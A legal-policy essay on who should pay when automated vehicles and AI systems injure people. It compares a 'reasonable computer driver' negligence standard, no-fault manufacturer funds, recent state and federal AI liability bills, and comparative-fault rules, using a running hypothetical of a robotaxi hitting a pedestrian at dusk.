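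The victim also doesn't have to find out whether the model made the mistake. Koopman cites an incident in January 2024 in which a remote worker's wrong command caused a Waymo taxi to run a red light, and a moped rider lost control and fell. Koopman worries that companies will call such workers "assistants" and say the software was driving, which would leave no careless human driver and force the victim to prove a design defect. If the software is legally a driver, running the light is a breach whether the model or the remote worker made the mistake.

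The side effects of retraining are no longer a defense, because P has not proposed retraining. People hurt when a taxi brakes for a shadow would also have claims, since a human who stops suddenly for no reason can be negligent too. But they would still have to overcome the usual assumption that the driver behind is at fault. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars and is never found at fault. They want safety statistics to count those crashes, but a court applying a fault standard might leave most of the cost with the drivers behind.

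### Which abilities the careful driver has

Critics can object that machines fail in ways that people don't. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. Cruise settled with her for roughly $10 million.

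Dragging a woman while pulling over was a very strange mistake, but comparing the Cruise car to a human driver still works well, because nobody has to explain why the software pulled over. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen reasons that a human who dragged her would be liable for making her injuries worse, so Cruise would be liable in theory too.

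The comparison is less clear when the machine can do things that people can't. In Tempe, Uber's car was still about 370 feet away when it detected the pedestrian. A human driver with that information would have had plenty of time to brake, but one relying on eyesight and headlights might have seen her much later. "Similar circumstances" in Widen and Koopman's standard could refer to either driver's situation.

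Ordinary negligence law offers a partial answer. Under the American Law Institute's current Restatement, a court considers a person's above-average skills and knowledge among the circumstances. A court could therefore expect a car with lidar to act on what its lidar detects. That would help P in the 90-foot case if the log shows that the model recognized P before a human would have. But the more of the machine's abilities a court includes, the closer it comes to asking what D's system could have done, a question that again requires testimony from D's engineers.

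### Whether human-level care is enough

Without that adjustment, a manufacturer pays nothing for crashes that an attentive human would also have had. Suppose an attentive human would have had six of the ten late-braking crashes in O's fleet. D then pays $4 million a year for the other four. If D bears the whole $5 million burden of retraining, including the extra rear-end collisions, it saves $1 million by not retraining, even though retraining would prevent twice as much harm as it costs.

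Machines can already outperform an attentive human in some emergencies. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in simulations of fatal crashes, its system avoided 75 percent of the collisions, while its model of an attentive driver avoided 62.5 percent. A standard fixed at the human level would not require a system to avoid those additional collisions.

Abbott would raise the standard over time. Courts would eventually compare computers with other computers, so that if an automated Audi hit a child, the jury could hear how quickly automated Volvos stop. He leaves open whether the measure should be the average system, the customary one or the safest. This could work for a simple stopping distance. In a case like P's, someone would have to run a rival's software on D's log, which was recorded with different sensors from the rival's, and the rival would object that its software is a trade secret.

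Widen and Koopman have an easier answer because they keep product liability alongside negligence. If the taxi drove worse than a careful human, P can bring the cheaper negligence claim. If it drove as well as a careful human but D had a better design available, P can still bring the more expensive product liability claim. Human-level care is therefore the minimum D must meet. Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence once the machine qualifies, so P would lose the product liability claim.

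### Negligence without a mind

A more basic objection is that negligence means failing to take care, and software can't take care. Koopman agrees that under current law negligence applies to people and not to products, which is why he and Widen ask for a statute.

The usual reply is that courts already judge conduct by an external standard. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbor's land, ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire and said he would chance it. His lawyers argued that he lacked normal intelligence, but the court held him to the standard of ordinary prudence. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner can't meet. Abbott draws on the same tradition when he argues that what the computer was "thinking" makes no difference to a victim.

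Courts excuse a driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel, and D might argue that a hidden flaw in a neural network is similar. The analogy is poor because a heart attack interrupts a person's driving, while late braking was how this model normally drove in that lighting.

D's better objection is that this is strict liability under another name. D is right that it may have to pay even if it trained, tested and released the model with great care. But P must still prove that the taxi drove badly. A taxi company is in the same position when an employee it chose carefully drives badly.

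Motorists' liability in negligence has also never depended purely on fault. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how courts across the common-law world raised the standard for motorists until it came close to liability without fault, partly because judges knew insurers would pay. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission concluded in 1984 that relatively few motorists would be liable if courts strictly applied the standard of an ordinary, reasonable road user. Still, if a defendant has to pay without having done anything wrong, it is fair to ask why the claimant's compensation should depend on how a hypothetical human would have driven.

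### Careful drivers in regulations and software

Regulators use the comparison mainly to decide which vehicles may drive themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law defines careless driving in nearly the same words. But the Act does not make this the test for compensation. Goudkamp explains that a 2018 statute makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, whether or not it drove carelessly.

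The guidance in United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, models how a careful driver reacts when another car cuts in. That driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The total of 1.15 seconds is 0.35 seconds shorter than the time in P's table. If P's expert used the shorter time with the same braking, the careful human in the 90-foot case would hit P at about 9 mph instead of 20. The regulation wasn't written for pedestrians at dusk, but D and P would argue over which figure to use.

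*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, goes further and expresses the duty of care as a set of formulas. It starts from the fact that no driver can guarantee safety, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from hitting it. Drivers instead make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. The formula for a safe following distance is:

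d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

v is the speed of the car behind, and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time of ρ, during which it might accelerate at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 mph, or 13.4 meters per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. The safe distance is about 33 meters. If the engineers assume that the car in front will brake only half as hard, the safe distance falls to about 22 meters. A court could easily check whether a car had kept the required distance, but it would still have to decide whether the assumptions behind that distance were reasonable.

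Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, Eyes ON". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts it with Koopman's version of the careful and competent driver, who also adjusts to the setting. The difference mattered after a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo said the taxi had braked to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a reasonable driver would have been taking extra care around a chaotic school drop-off. He similarly asks, about a crash involving a Zoox robotaxi and a car door, whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open.

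Koopman's version is closer to what negligence law requires, because a driver can be careless long before an emergency begins. It could also change the result of the 90-foot case. The attentive driver in the table stops in 85 feet at 25 mph, so P wins if a careful person would have slowed to that speed at dusk. But this kind of caution is harder to model than a reaction time. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) tries to write some of it as logical rules, using the parts of Britain's Highway Code that deal with junctions. Those rules call for defensive driving and for anticipating what other people might do, which leaves a good deal to judgment.

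### Nilsson and the statutes

One plaintiff has tried the approach without a statute. In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco when he collided with a Cruise test car that had started to change lanes and then moved back. In *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018), he sued for negligence alone, claiming that the car itself had driven carelessly. GM admitted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied that it had been careless. The parties settled within months, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent. Later plaintiffs can cite GM's admission as an example, but it doesn't bind other manufacturers.

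*Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, found that no legislature had yet adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard, although legislatures have been active on driverless vehicles. Governing's *States Move Swiftly to Regulate Self-Driving Cars as Technology Advances* (2025) counted 67 bills on the subject in 25 states that year.

Some states treat the driving system as the driver for the purposes of traffic law. According to Koopman, Oklahoma makes the computer responsible, which he calls laughable because a computer can't be accountable for anything. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer or operator a notice of noncompliance when an automated car breaks a traffic law. Greenberg Traurig notes that these notices inform permit decisions. They don't compensate anyone, although a victim's lawyer would want to see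 them. *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* (Hanson, 2026) describes a bill that would instead make the vehicle's owner liable.

The main federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases but would not create new liability rules. It was still in a House committee in May. A competing Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses on safety and on limiting where the systems may operate.

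A state can call the system a driver and still reject the negligence claim, as Utah has done. The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) makes the driving system the vehicle's "operator" under traffic law whenever it is driving, but bars negligence claims against the manufacturer or developer of a Level 4 or 5 system for injuries that occur while the system is engaged. A claim that the company was careless in designing or testing the system counts as a product liability claim. These limits expire on July 1, 2030. Until then, P would have to prove that D's model was defective, or accept at most $100,000 from O without proving any fault.

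## Making the enterprise pay without proof of fault

Utah's $100,000 payment is a small example of enterprise liability. The plaintiff would have to show only that the taxi's operation caused the injury, not that the defendant could have built something better or that a careful human would have braked sooner.

Abraham and Rabin (2019) set out the most detailed plan of this kind in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Their scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, would replace most lawsuits over injuries from automated vehicles with claims on a national fund.

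### A fund modeled on workers' compensation

Abraham and Rabin base their proposal on workers' compensation, which American states adopted about a century ago, when industrial injuries were overloading the courts. Employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return workers give up the right to sue them. Under the proposal, Congress would create the same arrangement for crashes.

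The makers of automated vehicles would finance the fund through assessments, based at first on each company's market share and, once there was enough data, on how often and how badly its vehicles injured people. An injured person would file a claim through the vehicle owner's insurer, much as American homeowners claim on federal flood insurance. An official similar to an administrative law judge would settle disputes, mostly on paper.

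The fund would cover bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle, whether the victim was a passenger, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Abraham and Rabin leave out Level 3 because somebody would have to work out after each crash whether the person or the system was driving.

| Loss | What the fund would pay |
|---|---|
| Medical bills | All of them, less small co-payments |
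| Lost wages | Up to $1 million, in installments |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $500,000, for permanent or long-term injuries on a fixed schedule |
| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs |
| Property damage | Nothing |

The victim could no longer sue the manufacturer or its suppliers for these injuries, even if the brakes had failed. Abraham and Rabin would keep claims for punitive damages where state law allows them, because sufficiently bad misconduct shows that the assessments did not deter it. They would also keep ordinary claims against outsiders, such as a hacker or a highway authority.

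The scheme would start when 25 percent of registered vehicles are Level 4 or 5, though its authors say this figure could change. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so the threshold is about 70 million automated ones, while robotaxi companies have thousands. Until the scheme starts, P would have to use ordinary tort law.

### What P would collect

Suppose the scheme is in force and P's $1 million loss is $300,000 in medical bills, $400,000 in lost wages and $300,000 for pain and suffering. The fund pays the first two almost in full. It pays for pain and suffering only if P's injury is on the schedule, so P receives about $700,000 if the injury heals completely and perhaps $1 million if it leaves a permanent disability. P doesn't need an expert on neural networks and may not need a lawyer. We estimated earlier that P would keep $133,000 from a design claim and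 $513,000 from a claim against the computer driver.

P's carelessness matters only if it was extreme. Abraham and Rabin give the example of a pedestrian who steps directly in front of an automated vehicle. They would not treat the pedestrian's injuries as arising from the vehicle's operation. P was 90 or 120 feet away, and prompt braking would have prevented the crash, so the fund should pay. If P had stepped out 30 feet ahead, no taxi traveling at 30 mph could have stopped, and the fund could refuse to pay. The parties would still dispute cases in between, but they would be arguing about stopping distances, which are much easier to establish than the merits of a model nobody has trained.

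The fund would not cover injuries that it could prove were caused by an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install a software update. If D had released the retrained model and O had not installed it, P would have to sue O. The fund would therefore save money by blaming O, and P would lose the quick payment that is the scheme's main attraction. It would be better for the fund to pay P and then try to recover the money from O.

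### Doubts about the alternative design

Abraham and Rabin think product liability law can cope with the early years of automation but will work badly once automated vehicles are common, partly because the reasonable alternative design will become "increasingly indeterminate". By then, they expect most vehicles to run largely uniform software that machine learning continuously revises. That uniformity would presumably leave plaintiffs without a rival product to point to. Any differences between designs would be technical, and often trade secrets, so trials would become expensive contests between experts.

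The prediction that software would be uniform has not come true yet. Waymo's cars have lidar and Tesla's rely on cameras, so a plaintiff can still compare them. Continuous retraining also makes each release an alternative to the one before it. The plaintiff's difficulty is the cost of showing that the alternative is better overall. The expense of the trial is therefore a stronger argument for the fund than the supposed lack of alternatives.

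Abraham and Rabin also reject Geistfeld's twice-as-safe test. They expect automated vehicles to pass it easily, and they note that courts don't normally excuse a design just because it is safer than an obsolete one. A chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard.

### Charging the makers of all cars

Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a broader version in the Spring 2019 issue of *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine. The manufacturer would pay for injuries and property damage arising from the use of any car sold after the law took effect, including cars with human drivers. Victims would recover only economic losses, meaning medical expenses, lost income and property damage.

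Logue's argument is about deterrence. If courts weighed costs and benefits perfectly, negligence law would lead manufacturers to make every safety improvement that is worth its cost. But courts make mistakes, so a manufacturer may overspend on features that impress juries, or underspend because the rest of the industry does. A manufacturer that pays for every crash can ignore what a jury might think and install any safety feature that saves more than it costs.

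Even well-designed cars sometimes crash. Under negligence law, victims, health insurers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of those crashes. The price of a car leaves that cost out, so people buy more cars than they would if it were included. Under Logue's scheme, the price would include it. Safer cars would then carry a smaller charge, which would favor driverless cars if they crash less.

Logue also expects the proposal to improve human driving. Auto insurers can now track speed and braking and set premiums accordingly, but they gain little from doing this well because they cover only a fraction of the cost of crashes. Carmakers that owed the whole economic cost would want insurers to take on more of the risk and manage it. This is the most speculative part of the argument because it depends on contracts that nobody has written. Logue calls the proposal a rough outline and leaves open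 how long a manufacturer should remain responsible for a car and how poorer families would afford one.

### Whether the maker's bill matches the harm

D's decision whether to retrain its model is a good test of the deterrence argument. As before, retraining prevents $10 million of harm and costs $2 million plus the cost of the extra collisions, which is $3 million for 30 collisions and $9 million for 90. If D pays for all the harm from either model, it will retrain if it expects 30 extra collisions and keep the original model if it expects 90. Both choices are right, and no jury has to estimate how closely people follow taxis. D still has to estimate this, but it pays if the estimate is wrong.

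Neither proposal charges D for everything, though. Suppose D has a fifth of the market and the fund is still setting assessments by market share. Four fifths of any saving then goes to D's competitors. Under Logue's scheme, D would not pay for pain and suffering, which by some estimates he cites costs more than twice as much as the economic losses. If economic losses are one third of the total, D's figures with 30 extra collisions are:

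| D pays | Original model | Retrained model | D's gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| A 20% market share of losses | $2 million | $2.6 million | −$0.6 million |
| Economic losses only | $3.3 million | $3 million | $0.3 million |

During the market-share phase, D would not retrain, even though retraining is worth $5 million to everyone combined. Under Logue's scheme, D would barely benefit from retraining, and with 45 extra collisions it would keep the worse model. Experience-rated assessments fix the lack of incentive in the market-share phase. Paying for pain and suffering fixes the weak incentive under Logue's scheme but makes the scheme more expensive.

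Who can claim also matters. The people in the rear-end collisions are mostly in conventional cars, and Abraham and Rabin discuss three ways to treat them: leave them with their tort claims, let them claim on the fund, or make them buy their own coverage. D reliably pays for needless braking only if they can claim on the fund. Under the other two options, D would have a strong incentive to protect pedestrians and a weak one to avoid being hit from behind, the same imbalance expensive lawsuits already produce.

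### Who controls the risk, and who can price it

Both proposals assume that manufacturers are best placed to reduce the risk. This is mostly right for learned behavior in a Level 4 vehicle, because the model's developer chooses the training data, the penalties and the release date, and a passenger cannot make the model brake sooner. But O decides where the taxis run, the city controls how well its crossings are lit, and the vehicle's manufacturer may not have trained the model.

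Abraham and Rabin would make the vehicle maker pay and leave it to recover money from suppliers by contract. That works if the carmaker has enough bargaining power. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complains that developers of the most powerful models use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix those models. A carmaker with only two or three possible suppliers of driving software could be in the same position.

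The second assumption is that the maker can include the cost in its price. Large fleets make this fairly easy. Waymo's reported rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the average injury crash cost $100,000, the charge would be about 7 cents a mile, compared with about 38 cents for human drivers at the benchmark rate. A bad update that disabled thousands of cars at once would be much harder to price. A developer that gives its model away can't recover the cost this way because it charges nothing for the model.

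The third assumption is that investigating fault costs more than the answer is worth. Abraham and Rabin cite RAND studies from 1987 and 1991. In one, legal fees consumed 45 cents of every dollar spent on auto cases. In the other, researchers estimated that a true no-fault system would consume about 7 cents. The 7-cent estimate may be optimistic, since Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that other no-fault programs have become adversarial. But a design-defect claim about a neural network is likely to cost more than an ordinary car case, so the saving could still be large.

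For a failure like the late braking, an investigation would mostly establish how D balanced one kind of mistake against another, which D already knows. For a crash like the one in Tempe, it would reveal more, including a deliberate one-second delay and supervisors whom nobody was checking. The NTSB found those things without a lawsuit, but it doesn't investigate most crashes. A fund that paid claims without investigating them would need some other way to uncover such choices.

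### Paying for crashes nobody could prevent

One objection is that D would pay for accidents no design could have avoided. Abraham and Rabin reply that what is unavoidable changes over time. If one car fails to send a warning to another, the second car may be unable to avoid the crash with today's technology, but its manufacturer will look for a way to prevent such crashes if it keeps paying for them. That is a good reason to charge manufacturers for accidents that research might prevent. For accidents that research will never prevent, the case for payment is instead that the victim needs the money and the manufacturer can spread the cost.

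Insurance can also spread the loss. Dickinson argues that when nobody can be shown to be at fault, private insurance bought by potential victims is more efficient than no-fault liability, although he also considers strict liability a viable path for injuries caused by AI. Abraham and Rabin object that insurance bought by owners or victims would barely influence design. For it to do so, buyers would have to compare premiums before choosing a car, and manufacturers would have to work out how many sales they had lost because of high premiums. They add that Americans are underinsured against long-term disability, which is what P should worry about most.

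Other road users might also become less careful. Abraham and Rabin call this a powerful concern where the victim was driving a conventional car drunk or distracted. They suggest excluding drivers who were egregiously negligent when the automated car had little to do with the crash. The effect on pedestrians is probably small, since someone who isn't deterred by the risk of being hit won't be deterred by the risk of receiving less compensation. The effect could be larger for human drivers under Logue's scheme, which would replace their negligence liability with an insurance market that may not develop as he expects.

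The last main objection is that charging only automated vehicles could slow their adoption by making a safer car more expensive relative to a more dangerous one. Abraham and Rabin doubt that this would matter much, given the profits at stake and how predictable the assessments would be, and they suggest a temporary tax credit for buyers. Logue's answer, a charge on every car, is better in principle because it favors the safer one. But it would raise the price of almost every new car, and voters would notice that long before any reduction in crashes.

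### Britain's insurers pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 creates a related scheme, without a fund, for self-driving accidents. The vehicle's insurer pays for death, injury and most property damage, with a reduction for the victim's own fault. It can then claim against anyone else liable to the victim.

If a British court reduced P's award by 20 percent, O's insurer would pay $800,000 and could then try to recover it from D. The insurer would have to prove that D was careless or that the model was defective, so D's design would still be disputed, but between two companies and after P had been paid. Experts costing $400,000 would take 40 percent of what P alone has at stake, but only 4 percent of the roughly $10 million at stake for an insurer with ten late-braking claims.

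The British rule also deals better with a missed update. If O had failed to install safety-critical software, the insurer would still pay P and could recover from O as far as the policy allowed.

D's incentive is weaker than under a well-designed fund because, when the insurer can't prove a defect, it bears the loss and raises O's premium. But Abraham and Rabin's complaint about premiums has less force here because O is a business buying many taxis. It would notice if one developer's cars cost far more to insure, whereas a family buying one car probably wouldn't.

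The Act has had little practical testing. Ministers had approved no vehicle as self-driving under it by the time Parliament replaced the approval process in 2024. The original wording also excludes a vehicle that a person needs to monitor, so O's insurer might argue that a taxi with a safety supervisor wasn't driving itself. As in the American proposals, a court would have to decide what it means for a vehicle to "cause" an accident when nobody has to show that it did anything wrong.

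### Strict liability for AI used for everything

That question is difficult even for cars. In a 2018 Jotwell review of Abraham and Rabin's plan, Ellen Bublick pointed out that crashes also result from snow, road design and the failure of roadside networks. The question is harder for a general-purpose model. If a chatbot gives bad advice about wiring and the house burns down a year later, an old fuse box and an electrician who skipped an inspection may also have contributed to the fire. A developer that had to pay for every harm connected with its model would in effect be insuring people against many everyday accidents.

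Rhode Island legislators tried to limit this by comparing the AI to a person. Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have made developers of very large models liable to injured non-users, however careful the developer had been. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models derived from them. Developers would have been liable only for conduct by the model that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. They would not have been liable if the user, or a business that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. A Senate committee held the companion bill for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*.

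The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) dropped the size threshold and also let users claim. It kept the comparison with a human, so it was closer to Widen and Koopman's computer driver than to a compensation fund. If P was 120 feet ahead and the taxi took 2.5 seconds to brake, it drove worse than a careful person and D would pay. If the taxi braked as quickly as a careful person but still hit P, D would have an "absolute defense".

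That defense extended to liability under existing law, so the bill could have left P worse off than no bill. P could have lost a good design claim because the taxi drove like a competent human, even if D had a better model ready. The defense was also poorly drafted, since it applied to a "covered model", a term the 2026 bill no longer defined.

Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, lists a House bill to let people injured by AI sue among the year's unsuccessful measures. TechNet (2026), a technology industry group, had lobbied against the bill, arguing that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. That argument is wrong, because a developer that pays for injuries saves money by preventing them. TechNet's stronger objections were that a developer that releases a model openly can't control what others do with it, and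 that no single human standard of care fits a system that both writes code and gives legal advice.

New Jersey's pending bill, A5607, goes further and omits the human comparison. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that chatbot providers would have a duty to ensure that use of their products "does not cause injury to a user", and could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots, and applies to both developers and the businesses that distribute them. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19, 2026, and it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. A court applying it would have to decide whether the wiring advice "caused" the fire without considering whether the advice was careless.

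The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, drafted in July 2026, avoids most of these cases by covering only catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute reasons that they cannot get the evidence they would need because it is held inside the developers' laboratories. P has the same problem on a smaller scale, but the bill would not cover P's claim because an injury to one pedestrian is not catastrophic harm.

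Federal proposals have been more cautious. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. In the text before the U.S. Congress, even the bill's strict-liability provision requires a "defective condition", so P would still have to argue about D's design. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

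## Dividing damages among developer, operator, supervisor and victim

Unless a compensation fund covers the loss, proving that D's model was defective establishes only that D owes some damages, not how much. P crossed against the light, and O's supervisor may have been looking at a phone, so a jury still has to divide the $1 million loss. Suppose the jury assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to D for the late braking, 35 percent to O for its supervisor's conduct and its own operating decisions, and 25 percent to P.

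*What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* (Edelman, 2007) reproduces a two-party verdict form that Colorado's supreme court approved for dividing damages. Jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent and whether that negligence was a proximate cause of the harm, then do the same for the plaintiff. If all four answers are yes, they assign each party a percentage of the combined negligence. They write down the total damages separately, ignoring the plaintiff's fault, and the judge applies the percentages to that total.

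### Percentages and cutoffs

Courts used to apply a much harsher rule, contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. The rule goes back to the English case of *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba 2020) lists four states that still have it (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia), along with the District of Columbia. P would collect nothing in any of the four states. The District relaxed its rule in 2016 for pedestrians and cyclists hit by motor vehicles, who now recover nothing only if they were more to blame than all the defendants combined.

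The other 46 states use some form of comparative fault. In a "pure" state such as California, the plaintiff's share of fault reduces the award but never eliminates it. In a "modified" state, a plaintiff whose share is too large gets nothing. Some modified states, including Georgia, bar recovery at 50 percent or more. A larger group, including Texas, bars it only above 50 percent. South Dakota instead allows recovery only if the plaintiff's negligence was slight compared with the defendant's.

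| P's share | Contributory negligence (Alabama) | Modified (Georgia) | Modified (Texas) | Pure (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | nothing | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 50% | nothing | nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 55% | nothing | nothing | nothing | $450,000 |

Fewer states now follow the pure comparative-fault rule. Votruba counted twelve in 2019, but Florida adopted a cutoff for most negligence cases in 2023 and Louisiana followed. Since January 1, 2026, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) has barred recovery by plaintiffs who are 51 percent or more at fault.

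The small difference between Georgia and Texas matters because people like round numbers. In Votruba's experiment, nearly 16 percent of those who blamed a driver assigned him exactly half of the responsibility. A jury that thinks P and the companies were equally to blame gives P half a million dollars in Texas and nothing in Georgia. Louisiana judges must tell the jury how its percentages will affect the award. Jurors who know about the cutoff may well prefer 50 percent to 55, since the higher figure would leave an injured person with nothing.

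Most states with modified comparative fault compare the plaintiff's share with the combined share of all the defendants. In negligence cases, Wisconsin compares it with each defendant's share separately, which could be a serious problem for someone hurt by an AI system with many suppliers. If a plaintiff is 25 percent responsible and four companies are each between 15 and 20 percent responsible, the plaintiff recovers nothing because their share is larger than any one company's, even though the companies are together 75 percent responsible.

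### When someone can't pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so P collects $400,000 from D and $350,000 from O. Under joint and several liability, P can collect the whole $750,000 from either company, which then has to recover the other company's share. If both companies are solvent, P ends up with the same amount either way.

If O is insolvent, P gets only D's $400,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, D pays $750,000 and has a worthless claim against O for $350,000. The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* includes an option to divide the missing share among everyone else who was responsible, including the victim. D and P would split O's $350,000 in the ratio 40 to 25, and P would collect about $615,000.

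California uses both rules. Defendants there are generally jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If P's loss is $700,000 in medical bills and wages and $300,000 in pain and suffering, D owes 75 percent of the first amount and 40 percent of the second, for a total of $645,000.

Several liability has become more common, according to Votruba. Its supporters can fairly object that joint liability makes a company with a small share of the fault pay everyone else's share, and encourages plaintiffs to look for the richest defendant. But when D and O have a contract, there is a strong reason to make D bear the risk of O's insolvency, because D chose to supply O and could have required it to carry insurance, whereas P chose neither company.

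Defendants can also blame people who are not in court, which lawyers call the empty-chair defense. In Louisiana, the jury assigns fault to everyone who contributed to the injury, including people who are insolvent, immune from suit or impossible to identify. If D persuades the jury to move 15 of its 40 percentage points of fault to the city for a broken street lamp, and the city is immune, P loses $150,000 under several liability.

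The supervisor's employment status matters for the same reason. O is liable for the supervisor's inattention if it employs the supervisor. If a staffing contractor supplied the supervisor instead, and 20 of O's 35 points are for that inattention, P may have to collect $200,000 from a contractor with few assets. The driving model has no share of its own, because its mistakes count as D's.

### Comparing a careless person with a defective product

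Section 8 of the apportionment Restatement gives two factors for setting each person's percentage of responsibility. The first is the nature of the person's risky conduct, including "any awareness or indifference with respect to the risk" and any intent to cause harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. According to a comment, this strength depends on how direct the connection is, when each person acted, and how the harm compares with the risks the person created.

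D's share should therefore rise if its testers had flagged late braking at dusk before the release. P's share rises because P knew the light was red. The supervisor knew the job was to watch the road, but the causal connection between not watching and the harm is weak unless a supervisor who was watching could have braked in time.

These factors give jurors no method for converting different kinds of carelessness into one set of percentages. Edelman, a mathematician and law professor, distinguishes cases where both parties' care can be measured on the same scale from cases where it can't. If one driver was 20 mph over the limit and another was 10 mph over, a jury could reasonably divide the fault two to one. Edelman's harder example is a landlord who removed asbestos badly and a tenant with lung cancer who smoked. The jury would have to compare how badly the landlord did the work with how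 much the tenant smoked.

For some of these cases, Edelman recommends measuring each party's shortfall as a fraction of the care that party should have taken. This suits accidents in which one person's care multiplies the effect of the other's. The dusk collision is probably one of them, because it happened only because P stepped out and the taxi failed to stop. Suppose D did 60 percent of the dusk testing that reasonable care required, and P took none of the care that a pedestrian should. Their shortfalls are 40 and 100 percent, so between the two, D gets 29 percent of the blame and P gets 71. That seems wrong, because P failed to wait half a minute for a light, while D released a model that endangered every pedestrian its customers' taxis would meet at dusk. The Restatement's wording lets the jury consider that difference.

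Edelman's method covers only negligence. Strict product liability adds another problem because D may have taken reasonable care, which is why the Restatement uses "responsibility" rather than "fault." Jurors applying the risk-utility test can weigh D's failure to make a worthwhile repair against P's failure to wait, but those applying the consumer-expectations test have to compare P's carelessness with a disappointed expectation. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California's supreme court accepted that such comparisons are untidy but allowed juries to make them.

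*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson 2024), an Iowa Law Review article on partly automated cars, cites cases from Nebraska, Montana and Nevada in which courts did not reduce a strict liability award for the victim's ordinary negligence. Iowa and Washington do reduce it. If P won a strict liability claim against D in Nebraska, the court wouldn't reduce the damages by the usual 25 percent for crossing against the light.

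Robertson describes good arguments for and against reducing a negligent victim's award. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, worries that reducing awards encourages automated-vehicle companies to perfect what their cars already do well, such as obeying speed limits, instead of developing software that anticipates other people's mistakes. P stepping off the curb is that kind of mistake. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey reply that without a defense based on the victim's negligence, the companies would bear too much of the cost and human drivers would stay on the road longer. The strength of this reply depends on how often victims are careless. If most claims against D involve careful people, removing the defense would cost D little.

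Percentages of fault are hard to predict under any rule. Votruba recruited 210 American adults online to read about Rick, who speeds through fog and hits a bus that has run out of gas and is partly blocking the road. About 82 percent of those who answered considered Rick negligent. On average, they assigned him 63 percent of the responsibility, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

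Real juries probably vary less, since they hear evidence and have to agree. Participants could also blame the weather or luck, which an ordinary verdict form doesn't allow. Excluding those options, Rick's average share is 79 percent of the combined average shares for him and the bus. Still, appeals courts seldom change a jury's percentages, so P's lawyer can't rule out that 25 percent will turn out to be 55.

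### Misuse and sole proximate cause

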